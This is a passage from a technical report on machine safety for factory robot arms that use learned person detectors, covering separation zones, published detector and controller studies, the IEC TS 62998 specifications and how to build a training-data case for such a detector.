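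What it offers is fewer stops for driverless carts, which the usual sensors can't tell from workers, as Himmelsbach and colleagues point out. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, the project behind the detector in the example hall, addresses this with three zones:

- In zone 1, the arm runs at full speed.
- In zone 2, it slows down if the detector finds a person.
- In zone 3, it stops if the detector finds a person.

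If only a cart is present, the arm keeps its speed in all three zones.

Slowing the arm first also allows a smaller stop zone. If the arm moved at no more than 0.25 m/s whenever someone was in zone 2, the distance formula would put the edge of zone 3 at 0.70 m instead of 1.35 m. Zone 2 would have to begin far enough out for the arm to slow down before the worker reached zone 3.

But distinguishing people from carts introduces a dangerous error that a laser scanner can't make. If the detector mistakes a person for a cart, the arm continues at full speed. Fraunhofer IKS therefore adds conventional motion detection, meant to catch people who are partly hidden or look unfamiliar, for instance in protective clothing. This should help when someone walks into an otherwise still area, but less when a worker stands motionless, and motion alone can't distinguish a worker from the cart beside them.

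Himmelsbach and colleagues considered using pressure-sensitive floors to tell workers from carts, but found that weight alone isn't enough, because a worker puts 25 to 60 kg on each foot and a cart puts 50 to 200 kg on each wheel. They preferred thermal cameras, which detected a person up to 4 m away, although clothing and helmets weaken the signal.

They also mention marking the carts with a code or having them transmit their positions, but don't pursue this because small firms want equipment that needs no extra installation. For a factory that owns its carts, identifying them this way seems the safer starting point. The system would have to recognise a few vehicles and could treat everything else as a person, so an unrecognised object would stop the arm. Someone walking close behind a cart would remain a problem, because the system might treat both as one object. A learned person detector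 is easier to justify where many different vehicles pass through, or where the factory can't modify them.

### Tracking separate parts of the body

A detector can also identify which part of the body is closest. ISO/TS 15066 sets different force and pressure limits for contact with different body parts, so a robot may move faster near a thigh than near a head. Bricher and Müller used this to slow their robot arm to a speed at which contact was permissible, without stopping it, so they left the braking distance out of their formula.

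They compared four kinds of network. The simplest draws a box around each person, the second traces the person's outline, the third estimates joint positions, and the fourth outlines each body part separately. To measure the delay, they had the robot controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera and timed how long the arm took to slow down. To measure the position errors, they compared the networks' results with those from a motion-capture system that tracked markers on a person's body.

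| Method | Longest delay | Distance walked in that time | Largest position error | Average time per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the person | 370 ms | 592 mm | 767 mm | 24.84 s |
| Outline of the person | 559 ms | 894 mm | 416 mm | 25.60 s |
| Joint positions | 305 ms | 488 mm | 206 mm | 22.81 s |
| Outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1,299 mm | 151 mm | 22.78 s |
| Laser scanner | not measured | not measured | not measured | 26.98 s |
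| No sensor, always slow | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 35.08 s |

The most accurate method was the slowest to react, but the arm finished the job about 15% faster with it than with the laser scanner. Part of that advantage arose because the comparison slowed the arm to the lowest speed permitted for any body part whenever the scanner triggered, while the body-part method often allowed a higher speed.

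The numbers in the example hall are optimistic compared with these measurements. The 0.20 m allowance for intrusion and error is large enough only for the fourth method. With the position error of the simplest detector, the required distance would grow from 1.35 m to about 1.9 m. The fourth method, however, has a delay of 812 ms, including the time the arm takes to slow down, compared with 0.5 s for reaction and braking together in the hall. If the total were 812 ms and braking still took 0.3 s, the required distance would be 2.16 m.

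Bricher and Müller calculated these error figures from averages and standard deviations, so single measurements can exceed them. Depth errors exceeded half a metre for some body parts at a distance of 6 m. However, some of the largest errors for the two whole-body methods probably come from the test itself, because the nearest point on the body didn't always have a marker. The delays are the longest measured in five minutes, but a safety assessment would need the worst case, including hardware faults and network delays.

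Some of the networks also failed to detect the person or part of the body. While the test subject lifted a box, the simplest detector found nobody, or gave an implausible distance, in 7% of measurements. The Fraunhofer team's detector had trouble in the same situation. The method that traces the whole outline had no such failures in any test. The body-part method missed the left forearm in 41% of measurements when the subject sat 5.5 m away with arms stretched out.

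Bricher and Müller describe their work as a feasibility study, not a system ready for use. They tested one person on one task, with ten repetitions per method and no formal statistics, and they call their comparison with existing equipment simplified. They want further work on robustness, cross-checking between several cameras, behaviour after faults, and certification. The study therefore supports the claim that recognising body parts can save time, but it doesn't establish that the arm would slow down whenever it had to.

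### Slowing down more smoothly

A simple speed limit can almost stop production when people are constantly nearby. The limit is calculated as if a person were walking towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, even if that person is standing still or turning away. ISO/TS 15066 allows a system to use measured speeds instead.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, make use of this. Their controller measures the person's position, speed and acceleration and predicts how close the person and the arm would come if the arm braked as hard as it could. Subtracting the minimum permitted distance from this prediction gives a safety margin, h. A control barrier function is a rule that keeps such a margin from falling below zero. It does so by limiting how fast the margin may shrink:

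rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h

With γ set to 9.65 per second, a margin of 0.50 m may shrink at up to 4.8 m/s, and a margin of 0.05 m at up to about 0.5 m/s. A margin of zero must not shrink at all. The arm therefore slows gradually as it approaches the limit. The controller picks the allowed movement closest to the planned one, and repeats this calculation 500 times a second.

They compared two versions with the ordinary speed limit, using the same recorded human movements in simulations that ran for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours). The first version could swerve freely to avoid the person. The second mainly slowed down and could leave its path only within set bounds.

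| Controller | Completed laps | Planned points reached | Average share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed limit | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier function, free to swerve | 994 | 62.91% | not applicable |
| Barrier function, bounded path | 789 | 92.91% | 81% |

The second version completed about 19 times as many laps as the ordinary limit, though it missed about one planned point in 14. The ratio probably depends heavily on how often the recorded person stood in the way, and would be smaller in a quieter hall. Parma and colleagues also ran the controllers on a real UR10e, a mid-sized Universal Robots arm, hung from the ceiling. A camera tracked 18 points on the person's body, and a radar sensor checked the position. The bounded version strayed from its path by 1.1 cm on average, compared with 2.3 cm for the version that could swerve.

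Parma and colleagues conclude that the method mathematically guarantees safety, but their test on the real arm shows that the guarantee has conditions. At some moments the margin was negative and the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had approached faster than the controller predicted and the arm couldn't reverse at once. The arm was braking or starting to move away, but the researchers acknowledge that this state is potentially hazardous. They suggest a larger minimum distance, which would reduce the productivity gain.

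The calculation also missed its deadline in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. The controller then repeats its previous command for two milliseconds, which is probably harmless on its own. But if the barrier function were the safety function, an assessor would have to examine each of these cases, along with the optimisation software and the estimates of human acceleration.

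A factory could avoid this by placing the barrier function between the policy and the safety controller, which would still enforce the ordinary speed limit. Tonola and colleagues use a similar arrangement, in which a planner keeps changing the robot's path to avoid slowdowns while a separate safety module enforces the limit. They report efficiency gains of up to 60%. In the example hall, the barrier function could adjust the policy's commands early enough to avoid many stops, and it would not need to be certified. However, the arm would gain less than in Parma and colleagues' simulations, because the ordinary limit would still be based on a worker approaching at 1.6 m/s.

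## What do the standards now ask of a sensor that recognises people?

The arm in the example hall has to begin its stop 1.35 m from the worker, so the detector must have reported the worker by then. Machinery standards have long covered stopping and simple sensors in detail, but they did not cover cameras that recognise people.

IEC 61496 is the standard for electro-sensitive protective equipment, such as light curtains and laser scanners, which detects people without contact. It covers a few known technologies in typical indoor factory conditions. Its test objects represent parts of an adult's body by their size and reflectivity. SICK, a German sensor manufacturer, describes a light curtain's detection capability as the size of object it reliably detects, such as 14, 30 or 40 mm. An inspector can push a 14 mm rod through the beams and check whether the output switches, but no rod can represent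 every worker who might enter the hall.

The general functional safety standards, by contrast, let designers use any sensor but give little help with showing that it detects what it should. These standards are IEC 61508, the parent standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, which cover the control systems of machines. They explain too little about systematic capability, a grade from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade indicates how confident engineers can be that design faults won't defeat the safety function, provided that people use the part as its manual describes.

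ISO also has a technical report on machine learning in machinery, ISO/TR 22100-5, but it expressly excludes safety-related sensors that use AI (AI Standards Hub, 2021).

### How the required risk reduction sets the tests

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), usually known by its number, TS 62998-1, deals with this gap. It applies to any sensor technology and covers distinguishing people from other objects, such as the hall's carts. It is a technical specification, which IEC uses when a subject is still developing or when its members can't agree on a full standard.

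The process starts with the machine's risk assessment. A table converts the required PL or SIL into a minimum performance class for the sensor, from A for very low risks up to F, and a higher class can mean harder tests. A follow-up document, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), or TS 62998-3, gives an example for factory sensors that rely on reflected light. Its table lists the darkest surfaces these sensors should be able to detect, measured by the share of light the surface scatters back.

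| Performance class | Clothed body part, visible light | Whole body, visible light | Clothed body part, near infrared | Whole body, near infrared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 4% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| C | 3% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| D, E and F | 2% | 3% | 2% | 6% |

For example, the committee based the near-infrared value for clothed body parts in class A, 10%, on published measurements of clothing. These had a median reflectance of 58% and a standard deviation of about 16%, and 10% is three standard deviations below the median. The class C value, 4%, is the lowest in the same measurements, and the class B value is the average of A and C. The class D value, 2%, comes from the existing standard for laser scanners. For a whole body at class D, the committee assumed 5% bare skin, with half of the clothing at 2% reflectance and half at 10%. The clothing alone then contributes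 5.7%, close to the 6% in the table.

These data describe what people wear in public. If a factory's overalls are darker or have reflective strips, the manufacturer should use the overalls' values instead or in addition.

For a learned detector, reflectance is only part of the problem. The Fraunhofer team's detector had trouble detecting people in fire protection suits. These suits can reflect plenty of light and meet every figure in the table, but the network may still miss a person wearing one because its training images contained hardly any.

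### Detection within stated limits

TS 62998-1 treats a sensor's detection capability separately from the dependability of that capability. Detection capability is the ability to detect an object within the limits of use the manufacturer specifies. Dependability is the ability to do so whenever needed, despite dirt, vibration or bad weather. The limits of use play much the same role as an operational design domain.

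A late detection can count as a dangerous failure. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft due to replace the 2019 text, defines a "failure to danger" as one that leaves the sensor unable to perform its safety function within the stated response time. If the 0.2 s reaction time in the example hall rose to 0.4 s when the image was crowded, the arm would need another 0.52 m of distance, even if the detector eventually found every worker. Both texts limit how often environmental influences may cause a loss of detection where demands on the safety function are frequent.

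The draft's definitions fit a learned person detector rather awkwardly. They define detection as determining the presence or value of a physical property, which is something measurable about an object, and being a person is not measurable in that sense. A note allows classification as one step of detection, alongside steps such as receiving and filtering a signal, so the person detector is covered. But the physical properties that guide the tests are mostly ones an instrument can measure, such as size, position, speed, reflectivity and temperature.

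### Reporting confidence and combining cameras

A sensor can also report how much other devices should rely on its output. It can supply the accuracy and uncertainty of a measurement, such as a distance of 1.40 m, and the probability that a decision, such as "person", is right. TS 62998-1 sets minimum probabilities for use where demands are frequent. In the example hall, the uncertainty of the distance would go into the term Z_d of the distance formula, and a decision below the minimum probability could trigger a stop.

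TS 62998-3 allows a manufacturer to work out the decision probability from the results of verification, meaning tests with known right answers. This is better than reporting the score between 0 and 1 that a neural network usually produces with each answer, because a classifier can be wrong with a score close to 1.

The hall has three cameras, and both specifications have rules for combining sensors, which they call fusion. Whoever combines the sensors must re-establish the limits of use, monitored zone, response time and performance class for the whole system. TS 62998-1 also caps the performance class that can be claimed for two combined sensors.

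Fusion works best when the sensors make independent errors. Averaging two measurements of the same distance, with independent errors of 10 cm each, reduces the error to about 7 cm. Three cameras that run copies of one network see the worker from three sides, which helps when a cart blocks one camera's view, but all three share the network's blind spots. For several fixed sensors that watch one area, TS 62998-3 lists effects that manufacturers have to consider, including hidden objects and interference between sensors of identical design. The listed effects are physical and don't include blind spots that the sensors share because of their training.

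### The specification applied to a laser scanner

TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* describes how the German testing company applied TS 62998 to a sensor that does not use machine learning. The scanner, SICK's outdoorScan3, stops a machine when it detects someone in the hazard zone. Until then, testers could certify such scanners only for indoor use, because manufacturers had no easy way to show that the scanners worked in fog, rain or snow. The certificate allowed the scanner to be used on airport passenger bridges and on driverless vehicles that cross factory grounds.

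The principle of detection was already well established here, and the uncertainty was about how weather would affect the scanner. A tester can make fog, measure its density and thicken it until the scanner fails. The tester can similarly vary the lighting and the dirt on the lens of a camera with a learned detector. But there is no scale for how unusual a person's posture is, so the tester can't increase the difficulty gradually to find where the detector fails.

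The certificate also took several years of work with IEC, customers, suppliers and testing companies, including TÜV Rheinland, according to SICK's product manager. The manufacturer and the certifier had both helped develop the basis for the test. That is common in a specialised field, but it makes the first certificate weak evidence of how easily an outside company could obtain one. Developing a comparable basis for testing learned detectors would probably take at least as much joint work.

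### What TS 62998-3 requires of a learned model

IEC published TS 62998-3 in August 2023, after the first assessments under the 2019 text showed a need for more guidance on algorithms. It covers machine learning only briefly. It divides algorithms into those that engineers derive from requirements and those that use a machine learning model and training data. A rule that reports an object whenever a signal exceeds a threshold can belong to either category, depending on whether an engineer derives the threshold from requirements or a model learns it from data.

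The manufacturer of a sensor with a learned algorithm has three main obligations:

- Analyse the algorithm as part of the sensor's design, including whether its purpose is to detect objects, make detection more dependable or supply confidence information.
- Use training data "of sufficient quality", assured by applying suitable data quality standards.
- Follow either functional safety standards at the required level or suitable standards for systems and software engineering.

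The choice in the last item doesn't exist for conventional algorithms, which have to follow functional safety standards. The choice probably exists for learned ones because rules for hand-written software are hard to apply to trained weights. IEC gives ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 as one example of an alternative. That standard includes guidance on assurance cases, a broader term for the safety cases that are rare in machinery. A manufacturer could therefore use TS 62998-3 as a reason to build an assurance case. But another manufacturer could choose a less demanding software standard, and an assessor would find little in the text to support an objection.

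The definition of a machine learning model is also broad. IEC gives the example y = 3 + 7x, a straight line fitted to data. The same requirements therefore apply to a line with two parameters and a network with millions, although an engineer can check the line by hand.

The manufacturer must verify how the training data affect detection and how the algorithm affects the response time, even if another company developed the algorithm. The test set-up must represent the intended use. For algorithms meant to make detection more dependable, the tests must include objects at the limits of the stated properties as well as within them. Synthetic test patterns are allowed.

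The duties continue after installation. The manufacturer has to define how to analyse changes in the objects, the surroundings or the use of the machine, and how to check whether the training data already cover them. IEC warns that small changes can go unnoticed and still seriously affect detection. The document takes no position on models that keep learning in use.

The requirement therefore depends mainly on the term "sufficient quality", which TS 62998-3 doesn't define. Its example of a data quality standard, ISO/IEC 25012, is a general model for structured data in computer systems, with criteria such as accuracy and completeness. A manufacturer can use it to help find missing labels and inconsistent records, but not to establish whether 200 images of crouching workers are enough.

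The rules for radar are more promising. The strength of a radar echo depends on a person's shape, size and orientation, so it is hard to choose fixed test values. TS 62998-3 instead lets the manufacturer run a field test, record how dependably the sensor detects people and analyse the records at the end. The same approach would suit a learned camera system. However, the strength of the evidence depends largely on the length of the test, which the manufacturer may choose, taking the performance class into account.

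### From specification to international standard

IEC is turning TS 62998-1 into a full international standard. An earlier version, BSI's *Draft BS EN 62998-1 Safety of machinery* (2025), appeared in February 2025. IEC circulated a committee draft on 6 February 2026, and voting closed on 1 May. On 15 May IEC recorded the draft's approval for registration as a final draft. The next step is due on 26 February 2027, and the European listing gives 5 September 2027 as the publication date. In December 2026 manufacturers therefore still had to work with the 2019 specification.

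Several features of the IEC draft that matter for person detectors were already in the 2019 text, which covered classification, set minimum decision probabilities and had a normative annex on simulation models. Neither version provides for proven-in-use arguments, in which a manufacturer claims that a part is safe because it has worked in many machines for a long time without dangerous failures.

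That omission seems right for a learned detector. Failing to detect a person causes no accident if the arm is on the other side of its work cell, so years without injuries can hide many misses. Nobody would have recorded those misses without a second sensor. Retraining also changes the detector's pattern of errors, so the earlier record no longer applies.

IEC lists six main technical changes. They concern these subjects:

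- radiation from the sensors themselves, such as laser light
- security vulnerabilities
- the option of using real situations from the end user's site when determining the required performance class
- other objects that influence detection
- the relationship with other safety standards
- the use of models throughout a sensor's life

None of these items is specific to machine learning. The models in the last item are simulations and descriptions of a sensor, not trained networks. The annex on them could still help with a person detector, because simulating a worker falling in front of a moving arm is much easier than staging it. The annex includes a process for verifying a simulation model before anyone relies on simulated tests.

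The draft also has a wider scope: it applies whenever sensors protect people, whereas the 2019 specification applies only where product standards such as IEC 61496 don't exist or lack necessary provisions. The difference is small for a learned person detector, because no product standard covered it.

The draft may give machine learning more weight because it lists TS 62998-3 as a normative reference, which means that at least part of that document's content counts as requirements. But the list of changes mentions TS 62998-3 only in connection with other objects near the person, so it is unclear how far its passages on training data would become binding.

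### What ISO/IEC TS 22440 adds

ISO and IEC are also working on the problem from the AI side with ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to add requirements to the survey of methods in ISO/IEC TR 5469. That report, published in 2024, sorts AI by usage level and technology class. BSI describes a joint working group of specialists in AI and in functional safety.

ISO and IEC first planned a single document, but on 6 May 2024 they deleted that project and divided the work into requirements, guidance and examples of application. The part on requirements covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469, including the two that the partition combines. ISO and IEC intend this part to be used with functional safety standards, so it won't replace ISO 13849 or IEC 62061.

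The TS 22440 series was still incomplete in 2026. The latest known milestone for any part came on 11 April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of the examples. Once finished, TS 22440 will still be a technical specification, the same provisional form as TS 62998-1.

### Questions about training data that remain open

An engineer who wants to build the hall's person detector in line with TS 62998-3 would soon have to answer questions like these:

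| Question | What TS 62998-3 offers |
|---|---|
| How many images of crouching workers are enough? | Data "of sufficient quality", with no number |
| Which postures, loads and clothes must the images show? | Physical properties and their limits, which the manufacturer derives from the intended use |
| How many labels may be wrong? | A general reference to data quality standards |
| How different must the test images be from the training images? | A test set-up that represents the intended use |
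| What if a supplier trained the original network on unknown images? | A duty to verify the effect of the training data |
| Which changes in the hall require new training? | A duty to define how to analyse changes |

TS 22440 will probably not settle these points either. It has to serve every industry and every type of AI, so it isn't the place to set a minimum number of crouching workers. It could require manufacturers to justify their choice of data, but someone who knows factories would still have to decide what counts as a good justification.

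Some more specialised documents go further, such as ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, including its data, and the German test principles GS-BAU-71, which cover how well a detector must find people. But for a robot arm in a factory, the manufacturer has to propose the answers and persuade an assessor to accept them, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about the same set of images.

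## What does the data case for a person detector contain?

Factory standards leave manufacturers to decide which images a person detector needs and how many are enough. Aviation, by contrast, has detailed requirements for the data behind a learned function, and the car industry has a lifecycle for developing one in repeated rounds. Neither formally applies to factory machines, but together they cover most of what a manufacturer needs for the example hall.

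### Learning assurance and the automotive lifecycle

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, calls its method learning assurance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as everything a developer does to find and correct errors in the learning process, until there is enough confidence that the function performs as required. Aircraft developers normally follow a V-shaped process, in which they break requirements down step by step and then test upwards against each level. EASA's March 2024 concept paper extends the V into a W. Developers first prepare the data, train the model and verify it. They then convert the model for the computer it will run on and verify it again, because the conversion can change some of its outputs.

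The concept paper sets objectives but, as Werner and colleagues point out, doesn't specify the tools for meeting them. EASA (2026) is still revising the paper and invited comments until 12 August on a third issue, which adds techniques such as reinforcement learning.

The US-based body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are also jointly writing an industry standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. According to their slides on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, and only up to assurance level C on a scale where A is the strictest. The committee chose these limits because the technology is new. After a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target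 date of 31 December.

Kurzidem and colleagues applied the lifecycle from ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's 2024 document, to their factory detector. The lifecycle has five activities: setting safety requirements, specifying and collecting data, choosing a model, evaluating it, and dealing with the weaknesses found. The developers repeat these until the evidence supports a safety argument. If they can't meet a requirement, they have to renegotiate it with the other people responsible for the system. They also improve the specification along with the detector, because nobody can specify a person detector fully at the start.

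For the hall, the automotive lifecycle provides a way to derive a requirement on the model from a hazard. Aviation mainly adds a list of properties that the data must have.

### From the hazard to a requirement on the detector

The case starts with the hazard that the moving arm could strike a worker. Kurzidem and colleagues derived one requirement for the whole system from their risk assessment: a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable. They divided this requirement among the parts of the system, such as physical guards, control software and the detector. The detector must have a sufficiently low miss rate within the operational design domain.

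In the example hall, the requirement must also specify timing and distance. The detector has to report a worker early enough for the arm to start braking when the worker is 1.35 m away, and the 0.2 s reaction time has to include the detector's computation. A detector that finds every worker, but only at one metre, would have a miss rate of zero and still let the arm hit someone.

Kurzidem and colleagues describe this step from system to model as difficult and consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the model at the outset. They recommend starting with a rough requirement and refining it in later rounds.

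A data case also needs a structure that connects the requirement to the evidence. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, in their thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with the Swedish research institute RISE, used a diagram method called goal structuring notation. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe within its design domain. Five smaller claims support it:

- The control logic fails safely.
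- The model is reliable and consistent.
- The data are good enough and traceable.
- Tests have verified the model's performance.
- The developers have identified the remaining risks.

Good data therefore directly support only one of the five claims, but the claims about the model and its tests also depend on the data.

### Writing down the operational design domain

The next step is to describe the conditions in which the detector has to work. Kurzidem and colleagues based the structure of their description on PAS 1883, a British document for automated driving, because they know of no standard description for industrial automation. Their description has three parts.

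| Part | What it covers | Where the limits come from |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Particles in the air, light levels, temperature | Standards for environmental conditions |
| Moving elements | People, vehicles, objects that people carry | ISO 7250-1 for body measurements, ISO/TS 15066 for speeds |
| Scenery | Background, fixed structures, places where a person may be hidden or in shadow | The layout of the production hall |

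Each entry names an attribute, its limits and any assumptions behind them. The entry for human movement contains the walking speed of 1,600 mm/s and the arm and leg speed of 2,000 mm/s used earlier. It also limits acceleration to 2,000 mm/s², so a worker who starts from a standstill needs 0.8 s to reach full walking speed. The stated assumption is that these limits hold for everyone the safety function protects. The factory has to ensure this, for example by forbidding running near the arm.

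The team also left mechanical loads and noise out of the description, and assumed that other measures deal with vibration and electromagnetic interference. If a passing crane shakes the ceiling cameras and blurs their images, the detector may fail even though every listed condition is within its limits.

The description for the model has to be more detailed than the one for the whole machine. EASA's examples of what to add are camera properties such as brightness, contrast and blur. Werner and colleagues want the description to include how often each value occurs as well as the permitted range. For the hall, "normal factory lighting" would have to become a range of light levels in lux. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson recommend roughly 600 to 900 lux for their system.

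The domain can grow during development. If the detector turns out to be sensitive to something nobody listed, such as steam from a cleaning machine, the team adds it to the domain description and collects data for it.

### Completeness: turning attributes into cells

A dataset is complete if it contains enough examples from every part of the domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into cells, with one dimension for each attribute, and count the examples in each cell. The table shows invented counts for the example hall, using four attributes with two values each.

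| Posture and visibility | Overalls, bright | Overalls, dim | Protective suit, bright | Protective suit, dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, fully visible | 900 | 310 | 40 | 12 |
| Upright, half hidden | 180 | 45 | 6 | 0 |
| Crouching, fully visible | 75 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Crouching, half hidden | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The table covers 1,607 images of people, and 79% of them show someone upright and fully visible. Only 16 show a crouching, half-hidden worker. A detector that missed all 16 and found everyone else would still find 99% of the people, so an overall score could hide the failure. An assessor who sees the table can ask for more images of crouching, half-hidden workers before anyone trains a model.

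The team can leave a cell empty if that combination never occurs in the hall, such as a person wearing a protective suit in dim light. It has to give a reason for the exclusion that an assessor can check.

Filling every cell is possible for a table this small. A more realistic version might have five postures, four kinds of clothing, four degrees of occlusion (how much of the person is hidden) and three light levels, which makes 240 cells. The detector may also be affected by the direction the worker faces (four values), position in the hall (nine), body size (three), walking speed (three) and the number of carts nearby (three). The total is then:

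5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 233,280 cells

With 50 images per cell, the team would need 11.7 million images. If labelling took ten seconds per image, one person working eight hours a day, 220 days a year, would need about 18 years to label them all. Dividing the light into six levels instead of three would double the work. Some attributes can't be divided into values. EASA points out, for example, that nobody can list every possible background.

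EASA therefore uses pairwise coverage instead, which the ISO/IEC committee also describes. Developers test the model on all pairs of design domain parameters. The nine attributes produce 627 pairs of values, and each image covers 36 of them. Posture and position alone have 45 combinations, so collecting 50 images of each pair takes at least 2,250 images, which a small team can manage.

The invented table passes this test for crouching, protective suits and dim light, although no image shows all three together. The hazard analysis has to identify which larger combinations are dangerous enough to need their own images.

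### Representativeness: matching the real hall

A dataset is representative if its examples occur in the same proportions as in actual use. EASA's definition also requires the examples to be sampled independently of one another, so a thousand consecutive video frames of one worker don't count as a thousand examples. A standard statistical test can compare the dataset with recordings from the hall on a measurable property such as brightness, but no such test covers everything in an image.

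Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose one in a thousand people recorded during ordinary shifts is crouching behind something. A representative set of 10,000 people then contains about ten such cases, too few to show whether the detector reliably detects them. If the team stages more, the dataset is no longer representative. A reasonable solution is to report the results for each cell separately and to calculate any overall figure by weighting each cell's result by how often that cell occurs in the hall.

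The Fraunhofer test set is deliberately unrepresentative. It contains 2,520 images with 7,532 marked people, including people who are hidden or fully covered by clothing. The detector missed about a quarter of the marked people, which probably overstates how often it would miss people during an ordinary shift.

Counting one attribute at a time can hide missing combinations of attributes. Kurzidem and colleagues warn about a dataset in which all the good examples come from bright daytime recordings and all the bad ones from the night. A model trained on it may learn to respond to the light. Both light levels are well represented, so the gap is visible only when light level and image content are counted together.

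### Collecting and labelling the images

The three ceiling cameras in the Fraunhofer laboratory record colour images and depth images, which contain the distance to each point. The team chose this set-up partly so that it could later calculate how far a person is from the arm.

The team collected images in rounds, looking for situations in which common detectors struggle. It tried several detectors on the growing collection and recorded more images whenever it found a new difficulty or too few examples of a known one. This is a much better use of time than filming ordinary shifts, which mostly yields more images of upright workers in overalls. Kurzidem and colleagues also recommend keeping a library of conditions known to trigger failures. Another factory could start with that list instead of rediscovering each condition.

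However, the search for failures depends on which detectors the team uses. A situation that today's detectors handle well may cause the next one to fail, and the team will not have recorded it. That is a reason to use the table of cells as well.

Staff at the institute labelled the images themselves by drawing boxes around people and carts. EASA also wants written labelling rules, and a developer who outsources the labelling has to set quality requirements for it.

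Labelling errors matter most in difficult images. If an annotator and the detector both overlook a half-hidden worker, the test counts the detector's miss as a correct answer. In a hall with three cameras, annotators can reduce this risk by looking at all three images from the same moment, since the worker may be obvious in one of them.

The data must also be traceable, meaning that someone can follow each image back to its source and repeat every change made to it. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson stored a time, a label, a file location, a dataset version and a checksum for every image. The checksum is a number calculated from the file and used to detect any later alteration.

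For each property of their data, they also wrote down what could go wrong, how to measure it and what to do about it. This four-part format follows ISO 8800. It would suit the example hall because it makes the developer say in advance what would count as a failure. The entry for completeness might list crouching workers as the risk, 50 images per pair of values as the measure, and staged recordings as the remedy.

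Collecting images of enough different people is hard because they have to agree to be photographed. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson found that this limited the variety of the thesis dataset. A factory would probably have the same difficulty, especially with visitors and temporary staff.

EASA allows developers to fill gaps in the data with synthetic images and altered copies of real ones, such as rotated or cropped versions. Test data should ideally be real, with synthetic images added for situations that are hard to record. Rotated copies of a photo of one crouching worker still show the same person in the same clothes, so they add less variety than the same number of photos of different workers would.

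### Independence: keeping the test images separate

EASA requires three separate datasets. The developer trains the model on the first, compares versions of it on the second (the validation set), and uses the third only for testing. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the other two.

The Chalmers thesis shows why this condition is necessary but too weak for images. Its system decides whether a person may enter a gated area with a rotating machine. The dataset had 1,800 webcam images in four classes: 650 of each of the two students, 200 of a third person, and 300 labelled "unknown". The students used 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, and no image appeared in more than one set. They trained four versions of the network and averaged each version's results over five runs.

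| Images used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full colour image | 97.5% |
| Full greyscale image | 97.6% |
| Face only, colour | 96.7% |
| Face only, greyscale | 86.5% |

Every person in the test images also appeared in the training images, captured by the same webcam in the same controlled indoor setting. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson acknowledge that the network may have memorised these similarities and that its accuracy is probably inflated. They had no independent set of images to check this. With about 180 test images, a single error changes the accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

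The data were weakest for the most dangerous error, letting a stranger in. The thesis describes the "unknown" images as things like background, objects and noise, so they gave little evidence of whether the network rejects strangers. The students note that visitors, children and contractors are not properly represented. They also found that versions of the network with similar overall accuracy could differ considerably in how often they made this error.

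The two students present the system as a conceptual prototype. It is useful as one because it shows that they could apply the documentation methods of ISO 8800 to a small project, and that careful records don't make up for narrow data.

The test set for the example hall should therefore show workers who are not in the training set, recorded on different days and preferably wearing different clothes. Neighbouring frames from one video should always be in the same set.

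Independence also conflicts with how the Fraunhofer team works. Suppose a test shows that the detector misses crouching workers. The team adds such images to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the test. The score rises, but part of the rise may come from adjusting the detector to this particular test. EASA warns that going back to change the data or the training can invalidate the test set, and the developer may then have to collect a new one.

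A project can use both approaches. The team can use its collection of difficult cases as often as it likes during development and keep another set locked for the final test. If the detector fails that test, the team has to be prepared to replace the locked set, so it is sensible to record more than one from the start.

### What the evaluation adds

Once the data are ready, the developer tests the model against each requirement and across the whole domain. The results go back into the machine's safety assessment. EASA also asks for tests outside the domain and tests with inputs designed to fool the model.

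One group of tests checks whether small disturbances change the model's answer. In an example requirement from Kurzidem and colleagues, adding a very small, precisely defined amount of noise to clear images may cause no more than 0.01% new errors. A team can test this on any image without relabelling it, since the right answer stays the same.

EASA would also like a mathematical limit on how much worse the model may perform in use than on its training data. A classic formula for this limit is:

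gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted probability that the limit doesn't hold. The VC dimension, d, measures how many different patterns a type of model can fit. For a network with a VC dimension of one million, ten million images and a δ of 5%, the formula gives a limit of 55 percentage points. With a billion images, the limit would still be about 9 points.

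Such a limit is useless for a safety function, and EASA concedes that the values for large neural networks are often too high unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. Other limits don't depend on the model's complexity, but they require a large test set. In practice, the case for the detector therefore relies much more on its test images than on any theory of how networks learn.

### Can a detector trained on public images meet the same requirements?

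The process described so far assumes that the manufacturer chooses the training data, but many developers download a detector trained by someone else on public images and use it directly or retrain it. Kurzidem and colleagues mention publicly available detectors as an option for their system, and used their own labelled images to evaluate performance.

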